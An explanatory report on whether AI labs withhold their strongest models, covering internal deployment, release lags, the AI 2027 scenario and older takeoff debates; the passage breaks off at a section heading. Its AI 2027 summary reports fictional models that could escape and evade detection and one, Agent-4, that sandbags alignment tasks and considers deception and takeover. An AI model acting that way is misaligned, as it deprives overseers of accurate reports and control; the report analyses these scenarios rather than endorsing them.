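# Do leading AI labs keep their best models to themselves? Withheld frontier models in AI scenarios

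## What does it mean for a lab to withhold its best model?

Several forecasts of advanced AI assume that the leading developer will use its strongest system for its own research and sell the public a weaker one, or none. These forecasts are narrative scenarios, which describe the next few years as a story with dates. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. In it, a fictional company stops releasing its top model in January 2027 and uses thousands of copies of it to develop the next one.

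Few real companies could withhold a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of today's frontier models and earn money by charging customers to use them. Once a model works, the company can give it to its own engineers the same day and decide separately whether to sell it. That decision matters more than it would for most software because AI models can now do a good deal of AI research. A lab can use a strong model to build a stronger one, then use that one to build the next, a process that researchers call recursive self-improvement. If the lab also stops selling its best models, everyone else will judge the state of AI from products that lag behind them.

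### From training run to product

Every frontier model exists for a while before outsiders can use it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that training alone has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to write code, solve science problems and behave like a helpful assistant by practising tasks and earning rewards for doing them well.

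Anthropic has disclosed that its employees widely used Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, while it was still in the later stages of development, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). OpenAI describes three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). During research, it keeps a model inside sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and closely monitors it at work. External deployment is last, when the company must also consider what millions of outside users might do with the model.

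Even light outside testing adds to the wait. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. In that time, METR ran a small number of its own tests and otherwise relied on Anthropic for scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

A lab takes longer to release a dangerous model because it has to build and test protections first, and few people would call that delay secrecy. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, such a model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already committed, in the 2025 version of its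 *Preparedness Framework*, to hold back even models at the lower "High" threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risks.

In this report, "release" means making a model available to customers or the general public. "Internal deployment" means a company's use of its own model for its own work, whether or not anyone outside can use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the second term for models that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues object that this leaves out models that do sensitive work inside the lab and are also on sale. They have a point, because under the narrow definition a model would stop counting as internally deployed on the day it went on sale, even if the lab's engineers kept using it as before.

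The release lag is the calendar time between a model's first internal use and its release. If engineers start using a model on 1 March and customers get it on 1 June, the lag is three months. The starting date can be unclear because engineers often work with early versions. A lab that counts from the finished model will report a shorter lag than one that counts from the first useful version.

### Four ways of holding back

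People who complain that a lab is withholding a model may mean several things. Often they mean that the company is using the model internally while testing continues and will release it to customers in weeks or months, a delay that is to some extent part of every release.

A restricted release gives the model only to selected outside organisations. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 this way, and organisations with a good use for it in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. Some people outside Anthropic can therefore judge for themselves what the model can do, but the general public cannot.

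The lab may also release a substitute. This can be a smaller model, which the lab can make by distillation, training it on the outputs of the large one. The lab then sells the small model and keeps the large one. The substitute can also be the same model with safeguards added. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents the two as a single underlying model, and Fable, the version for everyone, has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the safety documents that labs publish with new models, confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the safeguards are the only difference.

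For the scenarios, it matters whether customers get a smaller model or a safeguarded one. A customer who wants help with machine-learning research loses little by using Fable, since the safeguards mostly concern other subjects. A customer who gets only a small distilled model may lose a great deal, while the lab's own researchers have the large one to themselves. The arrangement with Fable and Mythos therefore does little to bring about the situation the scenarios describe, even though it looks at first like a lab keeping the good version for a favoured few. It would do more to bring that situation about if the safeguards blocked AI research itself.

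Finally, a lab may never release the model. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of systems to only ever be used inside the company. Nobody can recognise this case at the time. After two months of internal use, a model looks the same from outside whether its maker plans to launch it in the third month or never, and even the maker may not know which will happen.

The public isn't always worse off when a lab never releases a model, because labs train new models so often that a good one can be out of date before its launch. The important measure is therefore the capability gap, the difference in ability between a lab's best internal model and its best released one.

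On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's record of its models' progress, including three models it had not released. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the scores in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), using Anthropic's own version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one figure. The best internal model, from November, scored 186.3, which was 6.9 points above the 179.4 of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. For comparison, two successive public models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, were 4.7 points apart.

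Anthropic's public models had overtaken only one of the two older internal models by early December. The internal model from August scored 175.8, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 177.4. The public therefore had a better model within about a month, and it no longer mattered much whether the August model was ever sold. The internal model from September scored 181.8, which was still higher than any model Anthropic sold in early December.

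The index measures general ability, so a seven-point gap could mean a larger or smaller gap in the skills needed for AI research. Charnock and colleagues want labs to report how their internal models do on tests closer to that work, such as RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. Anthropic uses the November model internally but does not sell it, so the model is withheld in the literal sense. However, it was at most about a month old when Kaplan published its score, and an ordinary delay would explain why it was not yet on sale.

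### Why a lab might hold back

The simplest reason to withhold a model is that it is unfinished. Its training may still be running, or the model may work well only for engineers who know its quirks.

A lab may also withhold a model because it judges the model unsafe. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reported that by late 2026 many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. People inside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources were anonymous, and executives may not act on employees' fears. But the report does show that people inside the labs were discussing the withholding central to these scenarios as a practical option, and for safety reasons.

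The remaining motive is the one the scenarios assume. The lab could finish the model and make it safe enough to sell, but prefers to keep it for internal use as a researcher. Computing power may be more valuable for running experiments than for serving customers, or the lab may not want to show its rivals what is possible. Evidence that a lab is holding a model back for one of the other two reasons does not by itself support this assumption.

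A lab's reason for withholding a model affects when we should expect its release. The lab will release an unfinished model when it is finished. It will release a model it considers unsafe when the safeguards work, which could be next month or never. It will release a model it wants for research when withholding it no longer benefits the lab enough, for example because a competitor has launched something as good.

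These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, since a lab with the research motive has good reason to talk about safety, as the fictional company in *AI 2027* does. One clue is how the lab uses the model internally. If the danger is that a stranger might use the model to make a weapon, limiting access to vetted staff does reduce it, and a lab could honestly refuse to sell the model while using it all day. Staff-only access is much weaker protection if the danger is that the model itself might deceive its users or escape their control, because the staff are giving it work to do on the company's most sensitive systems. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical threshold, whatever the plans for release. A lab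 that cited the second danger to its customers but used the model freely in its own research would need to explain the inconsistency.

Labs will often act from a mix of these motives, and they can bring about the scenarios' outcome without planning to. If a lab holds a model back because it fears the consequences of release, and its researchers use the model in the meantime, the lab gets the same help with its next model as if it had withheld this one for that purpose.

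### How much the research use is worth

The scenarios call the size of that help the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster a lab improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' example, a lab with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier takes into account the time that experiments take to run, but it leaves out gains from using more computing power, which the same authors put at about half of all AI progress. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore speeds up overall progress by about a quarter, because half of it runs at 1.5 times the old speed and half at the old speed, which averages 1.25.

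The multiplier is distinct from the productivity gains of individual workers, which can be far higher. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. An engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish and for access to chips.

The nearest real measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Readers cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

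The advantage a lab gets from withholding a model is only the extra speed that model gives over the best one on the market, which could be very little if the capability gap is small. Even a firm figure of 1.9 would not measure this advantage, because the multiplier compares a lab that has AI help with the same lab without any. Competitors have AI help too, and they can buy some of it from that lab.

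### Two questions

How plausible it is that a lab withholds its best model depends on the form the withholding takes. A lab has reasons to release the model, since it has investors, competitors, and customers who can leave. It might still delay the release for three months or sell only a smaller model, but neither would lend much support to a scenario that requires a year of complete secrecy.

The second question is what outsiders could know if a lab withheld its best model. When a company releases a model, users find its faults in public, and the company often fixes them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that outsiders get no such signals from internal deployment. They compare AI with medicine, where a drug company must submit detailed trial protocols to the US regulator before testing begins, long before it has anything to sell. Anthropic's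 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, concedes that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". The public learned the August model's score in December because Anthropic chose to publish it.

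## What happens to the unreleased models in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. In 2025 and 2026 OpenBrain sells its models much as a real lab does. From January 2027 it keeps its best model for its own researchers and offers customers an older or cut-down model. The change is gradual, and several of the reasons for it are ordinary.

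### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

In late 2025, OpenBrain's customers have Agent-0, while its engineers already have Agent-1, which is good at many things and especially at AI research. By early 2026, Agent-1 gives the company a progress multiplier of 1.5. By then, several competitors have released models that match or beat Agent-0. One of these has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. As competitors catch up again late that year, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 and is easier for customers to adapt to their own work.

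Agent-2 arrives in January 2027 and triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. It is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, but weaker at judging which are worth running. The safety team finds that an escaped copy might be able to break into servers, install more copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain cites this danger in deciding not to release the model yet.

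By March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped build Agent-3, which programs better and much faster than any human. OpenBrain expects to keep Agent-3 in-house for the foreseeable future. In April the safety team therefore works less on stopping customers from misusing the model and more on making sure it does not develop harmful goals. In May the company still has no plans to release either model soon.

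In July, competitors start selling models that approach what OpenBrain had in January, and they lobby for regulations that would slow OpenBrain down. Under this pressure, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, and releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled version of Agent-3. Agent-3-mini costs a tenth as much to use as Agent-3 and is less capable, but it is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. In September the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. A crisis follows in October, before OpenBrain has sold Agent-4 to anyone.

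| Model | OpenBrain has it by | What customers get |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | The full model in early 2026, then Agent-1-mini in late 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nothing |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Agent-3-mini in July 2027 |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Nothing before the October crisis |

OpenBrain makes each of these releases when competitors are catching up, so the models customers can buy improve at roughly the pace of the second-best lab. How much OpenBrain holds back therefore depends on its lead as much as on anyone's wish for secrecy. If its competitors had been one month behind instead of about six, it would probably have had to sell Agent-2 in the spring.

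OpenBrain's stated reason for withholding Agent-2 in January, that the model was dangerous, also looks weak after the July release of Agent-3-mini. Outside evaluators get Agent-3-mini only a week before launch. One of them retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds it alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. OpenBrain sells it anyway, because customers can reach it only through the company's servers, where its safeguards are very hard to get around. The danger that OpenBrain's safety team found in Agent-2 was that it might escape, and withholding it from the public doesn't remove that danger while the company runs thousands of copies day and night.

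### Why OpenBrain holds Agent-2 back

AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when it describes OpenBrain's decision not to release the model, and adds that the company really wants to concentrate on its own research.

A footnote in *AI 2027* gives two less dramatic reasons for not releasing a model. OpenBrain is still getting large gains from post-training (all the training after pretraining), so it has no particular reason to launch a product now. Labs also often take a few months to release a model after they first see good results, partly because they attack it to find its faults. Either reason could apply to a real lab with no interest in secrecy.

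OpenBrain designed Agent-2 never to finish training. Every day the company updates it using data that the previous day's version produced. A lab that delays a launch because the model is still improving would normally run out of that excuse eventually, but OpenBrain can keep using it for Agent-2. By May the ordinary delay has become a policy without OpenBrain needing to make a second decision.

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), an essay from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, the scenario's lead author Daniel Kokotajlo explains why he expects secrecy. He guesses that the public typically hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay because they would fear a public backlash and fear that competitors would race harder if they knew what was possible.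 Privately, they might also worry that someone would shut them down. Kokotajlo compares them to the leaders of the Manhattan Project, who hid the atomic bomb from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut their funding.

These are predictions about how executives would feel, and Kokotajlo offers little evidence for them beyond the historical comparison. He does say he would be wrong if a lab could train such a system only on millions of conversations with customers, which would be hard to do in secret. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by assuming that Agent-2 can learn from other sources. It trains on data that AI models generate, on video games and coding challenges, and on recordings of people doing long tasks, for which OpenBrain pays billions of dollars. A real lab that learned a lot from its users would learn less if it kept its best model from them.

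Safety researchers have long treated the automation of AI research as perhaps the most important danger to watch for, because people could lose track of what is happening inside a lab that is speeding up. In early 2026, OpenBrain starts to cite the same danger as a reason to tell the public less. AI 2027 describes a gap between internal and public capabilities that begins to open at this point. The gap is widest in AI research, the skill the models are best at, so outsiders are slowest to notice progress in the area that drives the rest of the scenario.

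### Who knows about Agent-2

About 250 people are supposed to know what Agent-2 can do. Two hundred work at OpenBrain: 140 on the team that makes the models more capable, 25 on security and monitoring, 15 on assessing dangerous capabilities, 10 on alignment (the problem of giving a model the goals its developers intended), and 10 as executives. The other 50 are US officials: 15 at the White House, 10 each at the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and 5 at the US AI Safety Institute.

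OpenBrain tells the White House because only the executive branch could stop the company in time. Congress and the courts are too slow and divided. An administration on good terms with OpenBrain can also do it favours, such as cutting red tape, overriding state laws or holding back its competitors. Kokotajlo adds a more cynical reason in the AI Futures Project essay. A President who learned about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who had already agreed to keep it secret would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

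The government also has its own reason to leave the models unreleased. In May, the President's advisers worry about an economic crisis, but they are somewhat reassured that OpenBrain has not released Agent-2 or Agent-3, because models that nobody can buy are not yet causing job losses.

Britain is unaware of Agent-2 because OpenBrain agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute before deployment, but defined deployment as external deployment only. OpenBrain never offers Agent-2 to customers, so it never has to show the model to the institute. The European Union is behind for a similar reason, as OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. Charnock and colleagues object to this kind of narrow definition. It can leave a government with an agreement about a lab's most dangerous models but no information about the ones the lab uses most heavily.

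In August the White House gives its partners in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, limited access to isolated copies of Agent-3. Agent-4 exists a month later. When the allies learn about Agent-4 in October, they conclude that the Americans had been placating them with glimpses of obsolete models.

China, on the other hand, knows nearly everything, because its spies have been inside OpenBrain for years. In February they steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the model, by copying them in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab in the story, soon uses the stolen model for its own research. One spy keeps passing on OpenBrain's research secrets until August, and OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. So the secrecy mostly keeps information from American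 voters, Congress and friendly governments, and hardly at all from the rival it is meant to stop. Kokotajlo compares this to the Manhattan Project, noting that Stalin knew more about it than Congress did.

### The October leak

In September, OpenBrain's researchers begin to suspect that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better at some alignment tasks, as though Agent-4 had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that look for patterns in its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover even during unrelated work. The researchers set out their concerns in a memo, which a whistleblower gives to the *New York Times* in October.

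The public hears about Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to manage OpenBrain jointly.

The company had tried to prevent a leak. In the spring, when the government demanded security clearances for everyone working on the models, some employees sympathetic to AI safety lost their roles or their jobs over fears that they might talk. Even so, Agent-4 stays secret for only about a month. Agent-2 stayed secret longer, perhaps because nobody in the silo had found anything about it alarming enough to leak.

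After the leak, everyone knows that Agent-4 exists. This publicity brings more oversight in both endings of AI 2027, but it doesn't bring the public any closer to using the best model. The committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally, and nobody suggests selling it. In one ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. OpenBrain has Agent-5 by November, senior politicians and military leaders can talk to it by December, and the public gets it in mid-2028. In the other ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 off after bringing in several dozen outside alignment researchers to study it. Even after the company changes course, consumers still don't have the most powerful models.

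### OpenBrain's money and chips

On the *AI 2027* website, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing power. Its revenue therefore does not cover its computing costs, let alone its staff, as it enters 2027, when it withholds its models. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement by one of the scenario's authors, gives the same computing costs for 2026 but revenue of $45 billion, which would just cover them. For 2027 it projects revenue of $140 billion and computing costs of $100 billion.

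In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's revenue triples in the year that it stops selling its best model. Dean expects much of the growth to come from companies that hire AI as remote workers, and in the story that business takes off with Agent-3-mini in July. Growth before July is harder to explain, because competitors that can nearly match Agent-2 by the summer must have overtaken Agent-1 some time earlier, and OpenBrain would have been selling the weaker product for a while. *AI 2027* says it leaves out minor releases for brevity, so better versions of Agent-1 may have closed some of the gap with competitors.

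Dean also suggests labs could charge companies and institutions high prices for early access to sensitive models, such as ones that defend against cyberattacks. This kind of restricted release would let a lab earn money from a model the public can't use.

The supplement also estimates how the leading company divides up its computing power. The last column assumes the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

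| Use of computing power | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running models for customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The share of OpenBrain's compute used to serve customers falls from a third to about an eighth, but the amount grows because the company's stock of chips increases about sixtyfold over the same period. Measured in units of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, serving compute rises from about 75,000 in 2024 to about 2 million in 2027. If we multiply Dean's shares by the size of the stock in each quarter, serving compute keeps growing until the third quarter of 2027. OpenBrain takes chips away from its customers only in the last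 months of that year, when serving compute falls from about 2.2 million to 1.95 million.

Most of the compute share that customers lose goes to experiments. The AI researchers need only 6% of the chips, because OpenBrain already has more research labour than it can use and is short of chips to test the ideas. This shortage is also why the company distils Agent-3 before selling it. A model that needs less compute can serve many customers without slowing down internal work.

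None of this is independent evidence that labs will withhold their models. Dean describes the breakdown as a best guess, and he assumed the withholding before estimating how it would affect chip use. One reason he gives for the falling share is that the company delays its frontier releases in 2027 because the models are so useful in-house.

### How far the public falls behind

We can use the progress multipliers in AI 2027 to estimate how much the capability gap grows while OpenBrain sells nothing new. A "month of progress" here means what the company would achieve in a month without AI help. The multiplier is 3 in January and February 2027, which gives 6 months of algorithmic progress. It is 4 from March, and if it stays there through May, that adds 12 months. In June it is 10, which adds 10 more. The total is 28 months of algorithmic progress in half a year.

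Computing power, the other half of AI progress, keeps growing at its normal speed in the story, so it adds 6 months of progress in 6 months. The average of 28 and 6 is 17, so by the end of June OpenBrain's best internal model is about 17 months of ordinary progress ahead of the one it had at New Year. Its customers are even further behind, because at New Year they had Agent-1 while the company already had Agent-2.

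The result depends on the multipliers, which are educated guesses. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) suppose that an AI that can do all of a lab's coding makes the coding about 100 times faster. They estimate that algorithmic progress speeds up only about fivefold, because other parts of research are slower, and they acknowledge that the forecast relies heavily on intuition. The scenario and its supplements also don't fully agree on the multipliers. Dean uses an average of 4 for the first quarter of 2027 and 10 for the second, which would make the total 24 months instead of 17.

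The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts a smaller research speedup before AI can do all the coding than its earlier model did, and it puts full automation of coding about three to five years later. In 2026 the project also judged that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the story. If the multiplier had stayed at 2 for the whole six months, close to METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic in October 2026, algorithms would have advanced by 12 months and AI overall by 9. That gap is still longer than the six calendar months, but about half the size of the one in the story.

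The same arithmetic shows why the release lag can be misleading when research is accelerating, though people tend to use it to judge whether labs are becoming more secretive. In the table below, a lab always releases its models exactly six months after it first uses them. The story gives no multiplier for July 2027, so the last row assumes that it stays at 10 before rising to 25 in August and 50 in September.

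| Six-month lag covering | Progress multiplier | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A period with no AI help | 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| January to June 2026 | 1.5 | 9 months | 7.5 months |
| January to June 2027 | 3, rising to 10 | 28 months | 17 months |
| April to September 2027 | 4, rising to 50 | 103 months | 54.5 months |

In this table, customers go from seven and a half months of progress behind the lab to four and a half years behind, even though the lab keeps to the same release schedule and becomes no more secretive. The last figure is the least certain, partly because it depends on such a large multiplier. The gaps are also measured in months of progress at the pace of human researchers, who would themselves find improvements harder to make over time.

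Much of the gap in *AI 2027* would therefore have opened without any decision to withhold. If OpenBrain had released every model after an ordinary three months, its customers at the end of June 2027 would have had the best model from the end of March. The company would have made 18 months of algorithmic progress since then, or 10.5 months of progress overall. Withholding every model since New Year raises the overall figure to 17 months. By the story's numbers, a normal delay accounts for more than half of the growth in the gap, and OpenBrain's secrecy accounts for the rest.

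To stop the gap from growing as progress speeds up, a lab would have to keep shortening the delay before it releases its models. To keep customers only 7.5 months of progress behind, as in early 2026, OpenBrain would need a delay of about six weeks at the pace of progress in June 2027 and about nine days at the pace in September. Nine days is less time than METR had for its limited testing of Claude Mythos 5.1.

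## How do other scenarios and the older takeoff debate treat secrecy?

Long before any lab had a model worth keeping secret, people debated whether one project could improve its AI so quickly and privately that nobody else would ever catch up. They called the period of rapid improvement "takeoff". AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Whether one project could get that far ahead depends on how easily discoveries leak and whether the project can manage without selling its own technology or buying anyone else's.

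### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

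In this argument, Good doesn't discuss who owns the machine, whether competitors could copy it, or whether the owner would sell its services. His reasoning would apply equally if a hundred firms had such machines and rented them to everyone. So even if he was right about the intelligence explosion, it doesn't follow that a single secret project would end up ahead of its competitors.

Some people also doubt the explosion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that recent training methods improve models most at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, and that much of research can't be checked this way. Salvaggio also thinks a self-improving system needs varied input, and compares a closed one to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. This would be a serious problem for a lab that cut itself off completely, but a lab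 that only stopped selling its best model could still read other people's papers and buy new data.

### UberTool

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the ownership question in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors studying the business plan of a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries.

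Hanson thought history made UberTool's success unlikely. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a company that hides its tools has to find all those insights itself.

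Hanson also said that competitors stay closer together when information leaks, when they share technical standards and when they need to buy from each other. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier revolutions in the history of life mainly because information had come to leak more easily.

Yudkowsky agreed that these conditions mattered but thought AI would overwhelm them. He argued that an AI that improves AI gets better at making further improvements, whereas Engelbart's mouse didn't make Engelbart any smarter. It would also think fast, because transistors switch more than a million times as quickly as neurons fire. Yudkowsky calculated that a computer could perform a million billion sequential operations in about a week. Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's prediction as a single AI that grows within a few weeks, largely by its own efforts, from weak and unnoticed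 to strong enough to take over the world. At that speed, leaks would hardly matter because nobody could use them in time, and the project wouldn't need customers because it could run on money it already had.

By the end, Hanson thought the disagreement came down to how AI improves. If it improves through a few deep insights into its overall design, one team might find them first. In his example, twenty insights each double a system's effectiveness, making it about a million times more effective, which he still considered far too little for a takeover. If AI improves mainly by accumulating knowledge and small components, which developers can trade, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead.

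Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson described today's AI very well. General systems learned to do many different jobs, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture, but several companies built them within months of each other using similar methods, which is closer to Hanson's. Developers can't easily swap parts between models as Hanson imagined, but they can train on a competitor's outputs once its model is on sale. A lab can prevent this by withholding its model.

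Yudkowsky said he would be suspicious of a company like UberTool if it talked about future cash flows and returns on investment, because people who really believed in the plan wouldn't behave that way. Anthropic has been talking to investors in those terms. Salvaggio reports that it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in a public share sale planned for November 2026. But this is weak evidence about Anthropic's intentions, since a lab needs money for chips whatever it plans to do with them.

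### How big a lead would be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more exact in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technology and other strengths sufficient for complete world domination, and asked whether the leading project would get one. The answer depends largely on the speed of the takeoff. AI Impacts summarises his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

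Secrecy matters most in a takeoff of several months to a few years, because it might turn a lead that is slightly too short into one that is long enough. If takeoff lasts only a week, a leader who is six months ahead finishes before anyone else begins and has no need to hide anything. If it lasts thirty years, competitors have time to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or buy its products, and few companies could keep their secrets for that long. *AI 2027* and most other recent scenarios take place in the middle range.

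Bostrom thought governments might have trouble spotting a secret AI project because the research needed so little physical equipment. Frontier research now needs much more. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that foreign powers could detect a large project from its energy use and the movements of well-known researchers. Those signs would reveal that a project existed, but not how good its models were.

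A small project would also have needed a huge increase in productivity. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even this would give it only a modest share of world output. A billion dollars multiplied by 10,000 is $10 trillion, and the world economy then produced roughly $80 trillion a year.

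A project that starts out larger needs a smaller jump. OpenBrain, which spends $40 billion on computing power in 2026, could reach the same $10 trillion with a 250-fold increase. But it got that big by selling models and raising money from investors who expected it to sell more. A project large enough to need only a modest jump would find it hard to go unnoticed.

Grace also argued that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must therefore be improving at a similar speed. Bostrom's argument holds for a very fast takeoff. In a slower one, the leader has to reach that point without losing its lead or attracting attention. Christiano thought that an economically dominant company was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to take everyone else's.

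### Christiano's reply

Christiano developed the opposite case four years later. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, whose views had come to seem less relevant because Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build than the powerful AI itself, so someone will build the worse version first, and it will already transform the economy and the military balance. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

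He backed this up with an argument about investors. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then someone else could have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. This assumes that companies sell their weaker systems and that customers can quickly put them to use. If both hold, a secret project would have to overpower a world that already had AI nearly as good as its own.

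A project that sells nothing might also run short of money, because it has to rely on its backers instead of sales to pay for chips and research. If AI is making the rest of the economy grow very quickly, a fortune that was enormous one year may buy only a small share of the world's chips three years later. A company can avoid this problem by selling a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. A government can tax the growing economy to fund a project that sells nothing.

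Yudkowsky answered that regulation and bureaucracy slow the spread of new technology, and that prototypes are well ahead of products. The strongest system could therefore appear inside a lab while most businesses were still working out how to use a much older one. So far, though, Christiano has been right that labs would sell a long series of weaker systems on the way to stronger ones. His argument doesn't settle whether they will keep doing so once a model can do most of their research.

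Six years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that secrecy could bring a large advantage even in the kind of takeoff Christiano expected. He argued from historical cases that a country thirty years ahead of its neighbours during the Industrial Revolution might have been able to conquer them. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between three years and about four months might give a similar advantage. A few months later he realised that a key argument in the post was "importantly flawed". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the flaw, improves the original argument and updates his overall view accordingly. The historical comparison has an obvious weakness when applied to a lab, because a country thirty years ahead would have factories, ships and an army as well as good ideas.

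Kokotajlo is still having a version of this argument. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed him and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself by many orders of magnitude using a fixed stock of chips and almost no new outside data. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Patel put Kokotajlo's figure at over 50%.

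This is probably the most important disagreement for the question of secrecy. If Kokotajlo is right, a lab could stop selling its best model at the critical moment and lose little, because it would already own the chips it needed. Erdil's example of the speed was ten years of progress in six months, a rate at which a competitor three months behind would be five years behind in ordinary progress. If the process soon stalls without more chips and data, the lab has to keep buying them, and withholding its best product becomes much more expensive.

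### What the newer scenarios hide

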